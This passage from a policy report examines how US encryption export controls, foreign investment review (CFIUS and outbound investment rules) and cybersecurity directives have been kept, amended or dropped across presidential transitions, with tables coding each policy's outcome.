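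Trump's second administration shelved the AI Diffusion Rule and the ownership rule but kept the encryption rules. The instructions for the annual report, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Self-Classification Report for Encryption Items*, were still in force in July 2026.

### What an exporter must still do

The surviving rule is License Exception ENC, section 740.17 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A licence exception is a standing permission to export, on stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. A company with a new encrypted product goes through these steps, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out in full:

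1. It checks the destination. The exception does not cover countries under US embargo or terrorism listings, such as Iran and North Korea.
2. It works out how sensitive the product is. Most ordinary products fall in the lightest category. The sensitive ones include high-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code, tools for breaking into networks, and anything customised for a government.
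3. For an ordinary product, it decides the classification itself and can export at once. It then lists the product in a spreadsheet and emails it to BIS and to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The report is due every year on 1 February. A company that asks BIS for an official classification instead does not have to file it.
4. For a sensitive product, it sends BIS a classification request with answers to a technical questionnaire. It can export 30 days later unless BIS objects, though BIS can stop the clock while it asks for more information. Many such products can go to customers in a list of friendly countries as soon as the company has filed the request.
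5. For the most sensitive products, it reports its sales twice a year. Some sales to foreign governments still need an individual licence.
6. If it later changes how the product encrypts, it files a new request. Patches don't count, and neither does a longer key, for which the company only has to certify that nothing else has changed.

Encryption export rules still follow the three principles of January 2000, which are review, reports and a check on sales to governments. Presidents have changed the paperwork several times without changing how the policy works. Officials and companies fought over key length for most of a decade, but it now matters mainly in deciding which network equipment counts as sensitive.

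### Why reports lasted and escrow did not

Under key escrow, a customer in Germany would have been buying a telephone or program that US agencies could decode, and could have avoided that by buying from someone else. The scheme was voluntary, but it needed nearly every seller and most friendly governments to join in order to work. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at Commerce under Clinton, told Jarvis and Martin that everybody understood "it wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work". The reporting rules require forms and sometimes a month's wait, but they don't change the product the customer gets.

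The security agencies also benefited from the compromise. Reinsch recalled that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, officials preferred that they buy an American product over an Israeli, Russian or French one that Washington knew nothing about. The technical review gives the government a description of each sensitive product before the product reaches most foreign customers. These benefits gave the agencies that had fought for key escrow a reason to defend its much weaker successor.

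By the time Bush took office, tightening the rules would also have achieved less, because strong encryption was already in products around the world and its source code was on public websites. Lowande and Poznansky classify orders on export controls as reversible. That is true of the legal text, but a president who revoked the permission to export could not have recalled the software.

The best evidence that industry opposition was decisive comes from Jarvis and Martin, who studied why key escrow ended. They interviewed eleven of the 55 people they approached, all recalling events more than twenty years old. Some had lobbied against the policy and might overrate their side's influence. But McConnell, Reinsch and Dorothy Denning, an academic who had publicly defended Clipper, also put industry opposition at or near the top of their reasons. Only Richard George of the NSA clearly disagreed,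 crediting the court rulings and public anger over privacy.

Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper came out, agreed that the companies' claim about lost foreign sales had defeated key escrow, but he thought "nobody looked too closely" at it. Escrow products might have sold abroad if each country had held its own keys. The companies' opposition ended the policy, although nobody ever measured the sales they feared losing.

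### Had the technology already escaped?

Blaze instead argues that even before the government announced Clipper, software on ordinary computers could encrypt about as fast as expensive special chips, and that the growing internet needed cheap, reliable security that key escrow could not provide. By the end of the decade, in his view, lifting the controls was the only workable option. Product counts support him on how far the technology had spread. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products, at least 48 of which used DES. By December 1997 another survey had found DES in 281.

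The timing is harder to reconcile with his account. DES was widely available abroad in 1993, yet the government limited most exports to 40-bit keys for another three years and kept conditions on 56-bit exports until the end of 1998. In his 1996 order, Clinton stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. Free software such as Pretty Good Privacy had also spread strong encryption around the world, but most of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees thought it was too hard to use to worry policymakers much.

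The two explanations overlap, since American companies could lose sales to foreign rivals only if those rivals had encryption to sell. The spread of the technology made the industry's complaint credible, and the complaint persuaded the administration. This accounts well for what the government gave up but less well for why a president would keep the reviews and reports. Those survive because they do not depend on keeping the technology scarce.

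The export rules may also have lasted simply because most inherited policies stay in force, and a new president has little to gain by attacking a filing requirement that is easy to meet.

### Coding the encryption policies

No statute ordered any of these policies, so they all score no on statute. *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett 2001) describes the two acts behind the controls at the 2001 transition. Both gave the government broad power over exports, which allowed it to restrict encryption in 1992 and lift restrictions on most of it in 2000.

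Leaders of both parties worried that criminals and foreign adversaries would hide their communications. George H. W. Bush's Justice Department asked for the Clipper chip, and Clinton's White House adopted it. Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator, had earlier put language into a bill saying that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. The evidence that this concern was shared across later changes of president is weaker, because few leaders discussed export filings.

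Trade groups could not have opposed Clipper at the 1993 inauguration because the plan was not yet public, so industry opposition is scored as absent at that transition but present by the time Clinton dropped the plan. It is scored as absent again after 2000 because software companies had won most of what they wanted.

| Policy | Transition | Outcome | Statute | Owning agency | Shared threat | Industry opposed |
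|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions controls with the 40-bit limit | 1993 | Kept | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key escrow (Clipper) | 1993 | Kept, as an unannounced project | No | No: no custodians or budget line | Yes | No: not yet public |
| Key recovery condition | None: Clinton adopted and dropped it | Ended, 1998 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviews and reports (License Exception ENC) | 2001 | Amended, 2002 and 2004 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
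| The same | 2009 | Amended, 2010 and 2016 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2017 | Kept | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2021 | Amended, 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Kept, as of July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

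## How has foreign investment review outlasted nine changes of president?

Foreign investment review, like the encryption rules, began without a statute requiring it. President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order in 1975. The committee reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks, and the president can block a deal. Congress has since passed four laws that strengthened the committee, which has lasted through nine changes of president, eight of them between parties.

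### From filing to presidential decision

The Treasury Department chairs the committee, which also includes six other departments and two White House offices. It can examine any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. It can also examine smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and purchases of land near military sites. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 describes how a case runs:

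1. The buyer and the American company file. Filing is voluntary for most deals, but it is mandatory for some investments in critical technology and some in which a foreign government has a large stake. The parties can send a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice.
2. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. The committee weighs the buyer's intentions and abilities, the weak points of the business, and the harm that could follow if someone exploited them.
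3. If concerns remain, the committee opens an investigation of up to 45 more days. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.
4. The committee can negotiate a mitigation agreement, which allows the deal on conditions. The company might have to keep its data in the United States, separate its computer networks from the buyer's, or accept a director whom the government has approved. Member agencies then monitor compliance.
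5. If conditions would not remove the risk, the committee refers the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

These limits add up to 120 days, but companies that need more time to negotiate can withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the review. In 2025 they withdrew 61 of 207 notices and refiled 51. A deal that the committee clears gets a "safe harbor", which means the government will not reopen it unless the parties misled the committee or seriously broke their agreement.

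### Six layers in 47 years

Ford created CFIUS by Executive Order 11858, when oil-exporting countries were investing heavily in American securities. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), its purpose was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The order let the committee study investments but not stop them. The committee met only ten times between 1975 and 1980, so neither Carter nor Reagan had much reason to abolish it.

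In the 1980s the Defense Department started bringing cases to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but the department had to improvise to stop a deal. In 1983, when a Japanese firm tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel, the department classified the company's metals as secret, and the buyer withdrew.

Japanese takeovers led Congress to pass the Exon-Florio amendment in 1988. It let the president block a foreign takeover if there was credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security and other laws were inadequate. During a three-year fight over the wording, the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to remove "essential commerce" from the grounds for blocking a deal. Congress also dropped joint ventures and licensing agreements from the bill after the administration and industry groups objected, according to the Congressional Research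 Service's *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment* (2011). The amendment did not mention the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but Reagan assigned it the reviews in an executive order.

Two years later the power to block deals lapsed by accident. Exon-Florio was part of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which had to be renewed periodically, and lawmakers caught up in other disputes let the Act expire on 20 October 1990 (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The committee announced that it would continue reviewing deals under Ford's order. Companies kept filing, GAO's Allan Yendelowitz told a House subcommittee in *National Security Reviews of Foreign Investment* (1991). During the lapse the committee took one case to the president, the Japanese company Fanuc's offer for Moore Special Tool, which supplied precision tools for making nuclear weapons.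 Fanuc withdrew, partly because it could not tell how long the process would take.

Congress restored the power after ten months, as expected. Its *Defense Production Act Extension and Amendments of 1991* backdated the renewal to the day of the lapse and exempted the foreign investment section from the sunset clause. The section still has no expiry date, while most of the Defense Production Act needs regular renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

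In 1992 a French company with a majority state shareholding tried to buy an American missile business. Congress responded with the Byrd amendment, which requires an investigation when a foreign government controls the buyer and the deal could affect national security. Officials and lawmakers read the second condition differently. In 2006 DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, was buying a British firm that ran terminals at six American ports. The committee concluded within the 30-day review that the deal could not affect national security, so it did not investigate. Many members of Congress believed the law required an investigation. They introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment, and DP World sold the port operations to a unit of the American insurer AIG.

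The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 wrote the committee itself into statute, extended the definition of national security to cover critical infrastructure, and required annual reports to Congress. The House passed its first version by 423 votes to none.

Many members of Congress worried about Chinese investment in technology firms, and this led to the next law. In November 2017 the Republican senator John Cornyn and the Democratic senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to expand reviews. Trump signed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence act. It extended reviews to land near military sites and to non-controlling stakes that bring a board seat or access to technical information. It also introduced mandatory filings, lengthened the first review from 30 to 45 days, authorised fees and created an assistant Treasury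 secretary for investment security.

In September 2022 Biden issued Executive Order 14083, which tells the committee to consider supply chains, technological leadership, patterns of investment across an industry, cybersecurity and sensitive data. Trump revoked most of Biden's orders in 2025 but left this one, and the committee's 2025 report still lists it as guidance.

### The fast track

Trump added to the review system on 21 February 2025 with a memorandum, the America First Investment Policy. It called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and a faster process for investors from allied countries who avoid partnerships with American adversaries. Under the resulting Known Investor Program, frequent investors give the committee detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file.

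The programme is still small. Treasury started a pilot in 2025 and published proposed criteria in February 2026. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026), the criteria cover an investor's record with the committee and its ties to adversary countries, but don't formally limit entry to particular nationalities. In September a Treasury official told The National (2026) that the programme should go live early in 2027. Easier treatment for allies predates Trump's second term, as Treasury had already used the 2018 law to exempt certain investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom from some of the new reviews.

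### What happened to the caseload

The number of cases a policy handles is the clearest evidence that it still functions. For each change of president since 2008, the table compares the number of cases in the outgoing president's last full year with the number in his successor's first. It combines CFIUS's latest figures with the Treasury Department's *Information Regarding Notices and Presidential Decisions for Covered Transactions*.

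| Year | President | Full notices | Investigations | Declarations | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | George W. Bush | 155 | 23 | Not yet available | 0 |
| 2009 | Obama | 65 | 25 | Not yet available | 0 |
| 2016 | Obama | 172 | 79 | Not yet available | 1 |
| 2017 | Trump | 237 | 172 | Not yet available | 1 |
| 2020 | Trump | 187 | 88 | 126 | 1 |
| 2021 | Biden | 272 | 130 | 164 | 0 |
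| 2024 | Biden | 209 | 116 | 116 | 2 |
| 2025 | Trump | 207 | 114 | 140 | 2 |

Notices fell by more than half in 2009, probably because the financial crisis reduced the number of deals. Investigations jumped in 2017, before the new law, but part of the increase came from refiled notices, which the table counts again. Companies withdrew 74 notices that year, compared with 27 in 2016.

The committee's overall numbers barely changed between 2024 and 2025, even though a long government shutdown paused its review deadlines. The law firm Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026) also found that the first year of Trump's second term largely continued the pattern of 2024. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2023, 26 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. The number of notices cleared with mitigation conditions has been less steady, at two in 2008, 41 in 2022 and 15 in 2025.

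### Nippon Steel

Individual decisions are far less durable than the committee. In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy US Steel for about $14 billion. The steelworkers' union objected, and both Biden and Trump opposed the sale during the 2024 campaign. The committee could not agree and left the decision to Biden, who blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025.

In April Trump ordered a new review, and in June he allowed the purchase. The companies had to sign a national security agreement and give the government a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. CFIUS's annual report does not name companies, but it lists a case that fits, in which the parties filed in 2024, a president prohibited the deal in 2025, and the committee adopted a mitigation agreement after a new review.

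Trump did not have to change the law to reverse Biden's decision. Neither Congress nor any administration has defined "national security" for these reviews, and the committee follows the policies of the president it serves. This flexibility probably helps explain why no president has abolished the committee. A new president inherits a power he can use against deals he dislikes, and Congress seldom decides a single case by statute, though it did so with TikTok in 2024. The committee's survival is therefore weak evidence that any particular standard of risk will survive with it.

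### Outbound investment

CFIUS examines foreign investment in the United States. In August 2023 Biden's Executive Order 14105 created a programme covering American investment in China, on the reasoning that American investors bring Chinese companies expertise and contacts as well as cash. According to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), Treasury published the programme's rule on 15 November 2024 and it took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule bans some investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to notify Treasury of others.

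The outbound investment programme was 18 days old when Trump took office, and it looked easy to end. It rested on an executive order issued under an emergency powers statute that did not mention outbound investment, and its rule was recent enough for Congress to overturn under the Congressional Review Act. Trump's February memorandum ordered a review of the programme, but Treasury kept it running and had received about 100 notifications by October 2026.

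In December 2025 Congress codified the programme in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says the Act authorises $150 million for the programme in each of the next two fiscal years and keeps the Biden-era rule in force until Treasury replaces it. Treasury has until March 2027 to do so. The Act expires seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026), an article on Military.com. It is therefore due to remain in force past the presidential transition of January 2029, until December 2032.

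Treasury proposed the replacement, which is much stricter, on 22 October 2026. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that it would add hypersonic systems, supercomputing and biotechnology to the restrictions and extend them to countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would exclude investments of $50,000 or less and many purely financial ones, including stock purchases. The law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) says the proposal would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system.

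*Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, presents the proposal as evidence that rivalry with China limits how much Trump will bargain away. That may be too strong, since the same administration suspended its export ownership rule for a year. But the outbound programme did better than the AI Diffusion Rule. One difference is that the outbound rule had a narrower reach, producing only about five notifications a month.

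The codification came eleven months after the transition, so it cannot explain why the programme survived. But it makes the programme harder for the next president to end.

### Why business accepted review

Companies had a strong reason to report deals even though filing was voluntary. The government can investigate an unreported deal years after it closes, and the president can order the buyer to sell. Filing removes most of that risk. In 1990, George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese company to give up MAMCO, an aircraft parts maker it had already bought. The sellers had no duty to take the business back, so the buyer bore the disruption.

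Business groups also objected when the government threatened this certainty. In late 2006 the Bush administration let the French company Alcatel buy Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, but reserved the right to reopen the case if the companies materially broke their security agreement. A broad range of American and international business groups protested the loss of a final answer, though not the need to file. They lost, and the safe harbor still has that exception.

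Review also rarely stops a sale. In 2025 the committee cleared 67% of cases in the first stage, not counting days lost to funding lapses, and only seven withdrawn notices ended with companies abandoning a deal over security concerns. Presidents blocked five deals between 1975 and 2018. The law keeps filings confidential, which matters to companies whose share prices might fall on news of an investigation. Some firms reportedly spend money to avoid an investigation or give up good deals, but the Congressional Research Service calls the evidence anecdotal.

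Unlike key escrow, investment review does not affect a company's products. It affects a company only when it has a foreign buyer, and most buyers are approved. Industry also won its main arguments over the scope of review in 1988, before the system had real power.

### Coding the investment policies

Several of these scores are judgement calls. If only the committee's membership changed, the policy counts as kept. Borrowed officials ran the committee in its early years, so it scores "no" on agency for that period. Treasury staff ran it later, but it did not get its own senior official and fees until 2018, so it scores "partly" for the years between. Trade groups fought particular provisions but did not oppose review itself, so this counts as no opposition. The shared threat is hardest to score before 1993, when Congress was more worried about foreign buyers than the White House was.

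| Policy | Transition | Outcome | Statute | Owning agency | Shared threat | Industry opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | 1977 | Kept, barely used | No | No | No | No |
| The same | 1981 | Amended, 1988 | No | No | No | No |
| The same | 1989 (same party) | Amended, 1991 and 1992 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| The same | 1993 | Kept | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| The same | 2001 | Amended, 2007 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No |
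| The same | 2009 | Kept | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| The same | 2017 | Amended, 2018 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| The same | 2021 | Amended, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Amended, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biden's list of risks (Executive Order 14083) | 2025 | Kept | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outbound investment programme | 2025 | Kept, then codified | No | Partly: dedicated money authorised later | Yes | Unclear |

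## Which cybersecurity directives were kept, rewritten or dropped?

Presidents have set most cybersecurity policy through executive orders and directives, which few of their successors have simply revoked. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *The first hundred days of the Trump administration’s cyber policies* (2025), Biden's approach largely continued policies from Trump's first term, which had built on Obama's. New presidents have edited or replaced many of the orders and directives they inherited, and have made their deepest cuts to offices and staff.

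### Bush's classified initiative under Obama

In January 2008, a year before he left office, George W. Bush signed a classified cybersecurity directive, numbered both NSPD-54 and HSPD-23 because he issued it in his national security and homeland security series. According to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, the directive assigned the Department of Homeland Security to lead the national effort to protect computer networks and, with the White House budget office, to set minimum standards for civilian agencies.

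The directive also launched the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, which had 12 projects. Agencies were to run their separate networks as one, with a set of trusted connections to the internet. Homeland Security would install sensors to detect intrusions and later add systems to block them. Other projects covered the security of classified networks, cyber education and the risk of compromised equipment from suppliers.

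Obama ordered a 60-day review of cyber policy within weeks of taking office. He then left Bush's directive in force and made its projects part of a broader strategy. Homeland Security kept building the intrusion sensors throughout his presidency. His White House published a summary of the 12 projects, which Bush had kept secret.

The directive itself stayed classified until June 2014, when the NSA released it after nearly five years of litigation by EPIC. EPIC found significant differences between the directive and the published summary. Outsiders could see that the projects had continued, but for most of Obama's presidency they could not check whether he was following the rest of Bush's directive.

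### Critical infrastructure: four directives in 26 years

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power grids, water supplies and banks, whose failure would seriously harm the country. Private companies own much of it, so federal policy has relied heavily on voluntary cooperation. Clinton's 1998 directive, PDD-63, gave agencies five years to eliminate significant weaknesses. In December 2000 a commission set up by Congress found that the official in charge had no budget authority and too many other duties.

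Bush replaced Clinton's directive in December 2003 with HSPD-7, which told agencies to identify the most important assets, rank them and coordinate their protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the resulting list grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring the database and a second, classified list of the most important assets.

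Obama kept HSPD-7 for four years, then replaced it with PPD-21 in February 2013. The new directive shifted the emphasis to resilience, meaning the ability to keep services running through an attack, a storm or an accident. It dropped the specific instruction to list assets, but Homeland Security had to keep compiling the list because the 2007 law still required it. The list held 1,404 assets in 2021. A year later officials and companies told GAO it was of little use.

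Trump kept PPD-21 throughout his first term. In 2018 he signed the law that created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which took over Homeland Security's work in this field. Biden kept PPD-21 for three years, then replaced it with NSM-22 in April 2024. According to *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, NSM-22 kept Obama's 16 sectors, each with its own lead agency, and named CISA's director as national coordinator. It also brought back the listing of assets in a new form, with CISA to identify "systemically important entities", the organisations whose failure would have the widest effects.

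Bush, Obama and Biden each took about three or four years to replace the directive they inherited, and each replacement did much the same job as its predecessor. The second Trump administration moved sooner, starting with how government and companies work together. On 13 March 2025 Homeland Security ended the legal framework that had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in confidence since 2006. Days later Trump signed Executive Order 14239, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), which shifted responsibility towards states and local governments. It gave the national security adviser 180 days to review all critical infrastructure policies and recommend changes, and the White House listed NSM-22 among the policies to review.

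The deadline passed in September 2025. In December officials were still planning to re-examine NSM-22, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the policy documents required by the order were still unavailable, though the press had reported that a new framework was under consideration. Homeland Security had also closed the public version of its infrastructure database. NSM-22 remained in force, but the government had dismantled part of what made it work, so this report classes it as partly idled.

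### Who must approve a cyberattack

Presidents have disagreed more openly about offensive operations, in which the government breaks into or disrupts computers abroad. Here the dispute is over who must agree before an operation goes ahead. (A separate process decides whether to tell software makers about flaws that the agencies find.)

Obama's PPD-20 of October 2012 required consensus among several departments, including Defense and State, according to Lin (2022), in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*. The directive became public only because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it in 2013. The leaked text also required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or retaliation against the United States.

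Trump kept PPD-20 for nineteen months and replaced it in August 2018 with NSPM-13, which is still classified. NSPM-13 allows the president to delegate defined powers to the defence secretary for urgent military operations. The secretary can then settle objections and approve an operation without going through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions. A member of the military's Joint Staff said in 2018 that some decisions would always stay with the president. Critics of the PPD-20 process said it delayed operations unnecessarily, while supporters valued it for making officials think through the consequences of an attack, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*.

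Biden kept the delegation of authority to the Pentagon but changed how objections were handled. Under Trump, the Pentagon could override an objection from the State Department without giving a reason and without the White House knowing. Under the 2022 revision, Lin writes, the Pentagon had to tell both why it was going ahead. The change mattered most for operations that pass through a third country's networks, where the State Department has to handle the diplomatic consequences. Agencies could also raise concerns through a documented process for resolving disputes, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon to carry out*.

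Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican who co-chaired a congressional commission on cyber policy, resisted even this modest revision, warning that pulling back the delegation could undermine national security. Lin thought both sides had framed the question badly, since most cyber operations are too minor to need a president's approval and a few are too dangerous to go ahead without it. He wanted the policy to specify publicly which operations need approval.

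The second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 as well, but has so far extended its approach to private companies. In August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted companies attack foreign cybercriminals under government contract. The programme's directors must approve every package of operations in writing, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Another law firm, Wiley, says in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* that this process resembles NSPM-13's in many respects. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, cautions in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) that much depends on how much risk companies will accept.

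### From a voluntary framework to software rules

In February 2013, after a cybersecurity bill had failed in the Senate, Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, to write voluntary security guidance with industry. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. It sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and a company can use it to compare its present defences with the ones it wants. Later in 2014 Congress gave NIST a continuing legal duty to support such standards.

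Trump's Executive Order 13800 of May 2017 required every federal agency to manage its cybersecurity risks with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which had been voluntary guidance under Obama. NIST updated the framework in 2018 under Trump and in 2024 under Biden, when it added a sixth function, govern.

Biden went further after Russian hackers reached federal agencies through a software update from the company SolarWinds. Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 directed agencies to buy software only from suppliers that followed secure development practices. Suppliers had to sign a form, called an attestation, saying they did. CISA wrote the form, but each agency had to collect its own copies, and nobody checked them centrally.

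Biden tried to close that gap with Executive Order 14144, signed on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. Trump left it off his inauguration-day list of revocations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thinks this was probably because the two administrations agreed on many cyber initiatives. In June Trump amended it with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation’s Cybersecurity*. The table follows the section numbers of Biden's order.

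| Section of Order 14144 | Struck | Kept, sometimes reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy | Biden's opening statement | A new statement that still names China as the most active and persistent threat |
| 2. Software suppliers | 2(a)–(b): contract terms requiring suppliers to send CISA attestations, supporting evidence and a list of federal customers; CISA's checks and the publication of results | NIST guidance on secure development and on patches, mostly with later deadlines; supply chain risk rules; advice on open-source software |
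| 3. Federal systems | 3(a)–(b), including pilots of logins that resist phishing | CISA's searches for intruders on agency networks, no longer limited to "novel" threats; security guidance for cloud services |
| 4. Communications | 4(b)(iv): NIST guidance on internet routing; 4(d)(ii)–(iii): wider use of encrypted email connections; from 4(f), the duty to ask for quantum-resistant encryption in purchases and to promote NIST's standards abroad | Agencies' own routing security; encrypted lookups of internet addresses; encryption of email in transit; a list of products with quantum-resistant encryption; a newer encryption protocol by 2 January 2030 |
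| 5. Digital identity | The whole section, which encouraged digital identity documents for public benefits | Nothing |
| 6. AI | An energy-sector pilot of AI for cyber defence; research priorities, including the security of AI-generated code | Wider access to research data; tracking of flaws in AI software |
| 7. Agency policy | Minimum security practices for contractors; the detailed list of topics for budget office guidance | Shorter budget office guidance; a trial of machine-readable rules; a security label on internet-connected consumer devices sold to the government |
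| 8. Military and intelligence systems | A phrase naming three technical areas | The duty to write security requirements |

Trump mostly kept instructions that agencies could carry out themselves and removed those that would have put new duties on contractors, though the device label is an exception. Digital identity is a separate case, because the White House objected that it could help illegal immigrants obtain public benefits.

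The order appears to have removed only the software attestation rules Biden added in January 2025, leaving the 2021 scheme in place. It strikes clauses from Order 14144 but does not amend Order 14028, the basis of the 2021 scheme. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads it this way, but the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) says the order removed the requirement for contractors to attest. In January 2026 the White House budget office rescinded the memo that made agencies collect the forms and let each agency decide whether to ask for them. Order 14028 remains in force.

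The clauses Trump kept depend on agencies that now have fewer staff. CISA had lost nearly a third of its workforce by June 2025, just as the amended order gave it a wider range of threats to search for. Nextgov/FCW reported in December that the administration planned to reverse some of its cuts to cyber and intelligence offices in 2026.

Policy for military and intelligence computers followed the same course more slowly. George H. W. Bush's 1990 directive, NSD-42, stayed in force through six changes of party. On 12 June 2026, Trump rescinded it, together with Biden's 2022 memorandum NSM-8, and replaced both with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). NSPM-12 widens the NSA's authority and re-establishes the committee that sets standards for these systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security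 Systems*. Trump also issued a national cyber strategy and an order against cybercrime in March 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### Sanctions that lapse unless renewed

Obama's Executive Order 13694 of April 2015 lets the government freeze the American assets of people behind serious cyberattacks. It rests on a declared national emergency, which by law ends after a year unless the president renews it. Obama, Trump and Biden each renewed the emergency every year, and Trump renewed it again in his second term. These renewals are better evidence of support than an order's survival usually is, because they require a president to act.

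Each president also changed the order. Obama widened it in December 2016 after Russian interference in that year's election. Trump amended it on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. Biden's Order 14144 removed the requirement that an attack be "significant" and added new grounds for sanctions.

In June 2025 Trump changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in two clauses of the cyber sanctions order, but kept Biden's lower threshold for sanctions. The White House said the new wording would prevent misuse "against domestic political opponents". Nextgov/FCW's *Trump cyber executive order aims to amend ‘problematic’ parts of Biden, Obama* (2025) traces the change to a long-standing belief among Trump's allies that officials had used cyber and surveillance powers against his circle. The Congressional Research Service could not find a case in which the government had used the sanctions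 against a domestic person, so the change seems to have written existing practice into the order.

### Offices are easier to lose

Obama's 2009 cybersecurity review led him to appoint a White House cyber coordinator on the National Security Council staff, a post not created by statute. Trump kept the position until May 2018, when his new national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished it, saying that two other senior officials already did the work.

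Congress responded by creating a National Cyber Director in the annual defence act, which Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. When Biden took office 19 days later, the new office had no director or funding of its own. The Senate confirmed the first director that June, and the office received its own money in November. In 2025 Trump could not abolish the office alone. He could have left it vacant or ignored it, but he nominated a new director and gave the office work. By December 2025 it was overseeing the new cyber strategy and the review of older directives, Nextgov/FCW reported.

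Trump has idled the Cyber Safety Review Board but has not revoked the part of Biden's Order 14028 that established it. The board, whose members came from government and industry, investigated major cyberattacks much as accident investigators study plane crashes. In 2024 it blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. On 20 January 2025, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

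### The catalogue that nearly stopped

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a unique number, so that different organisations can tell when they are referring to the same flaw. The programme began in 1999. MITRE, a non-profit contractor, runs it, and CISA pays for it.

No president had set out to end the CVE programme, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, but in April 2025 MITRE's contract to run it was about to expire without a renewal. CISA extended the contract at the last minute, and in August two of its officials promised to support the programme (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA officials commit to supporting top vulnerability cataloging program*, 2025). CISA repeated that commitment in September 2026, when it published a plan to improve the catalogue's quality. The programme had by then added more than 67,000 entries that year,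 according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). Some specialists still question whether an agency with a shrinking budget should run the programme. Others object to the plan, which does not address the growing share of entries that lack a machine-readable name for the affected software.

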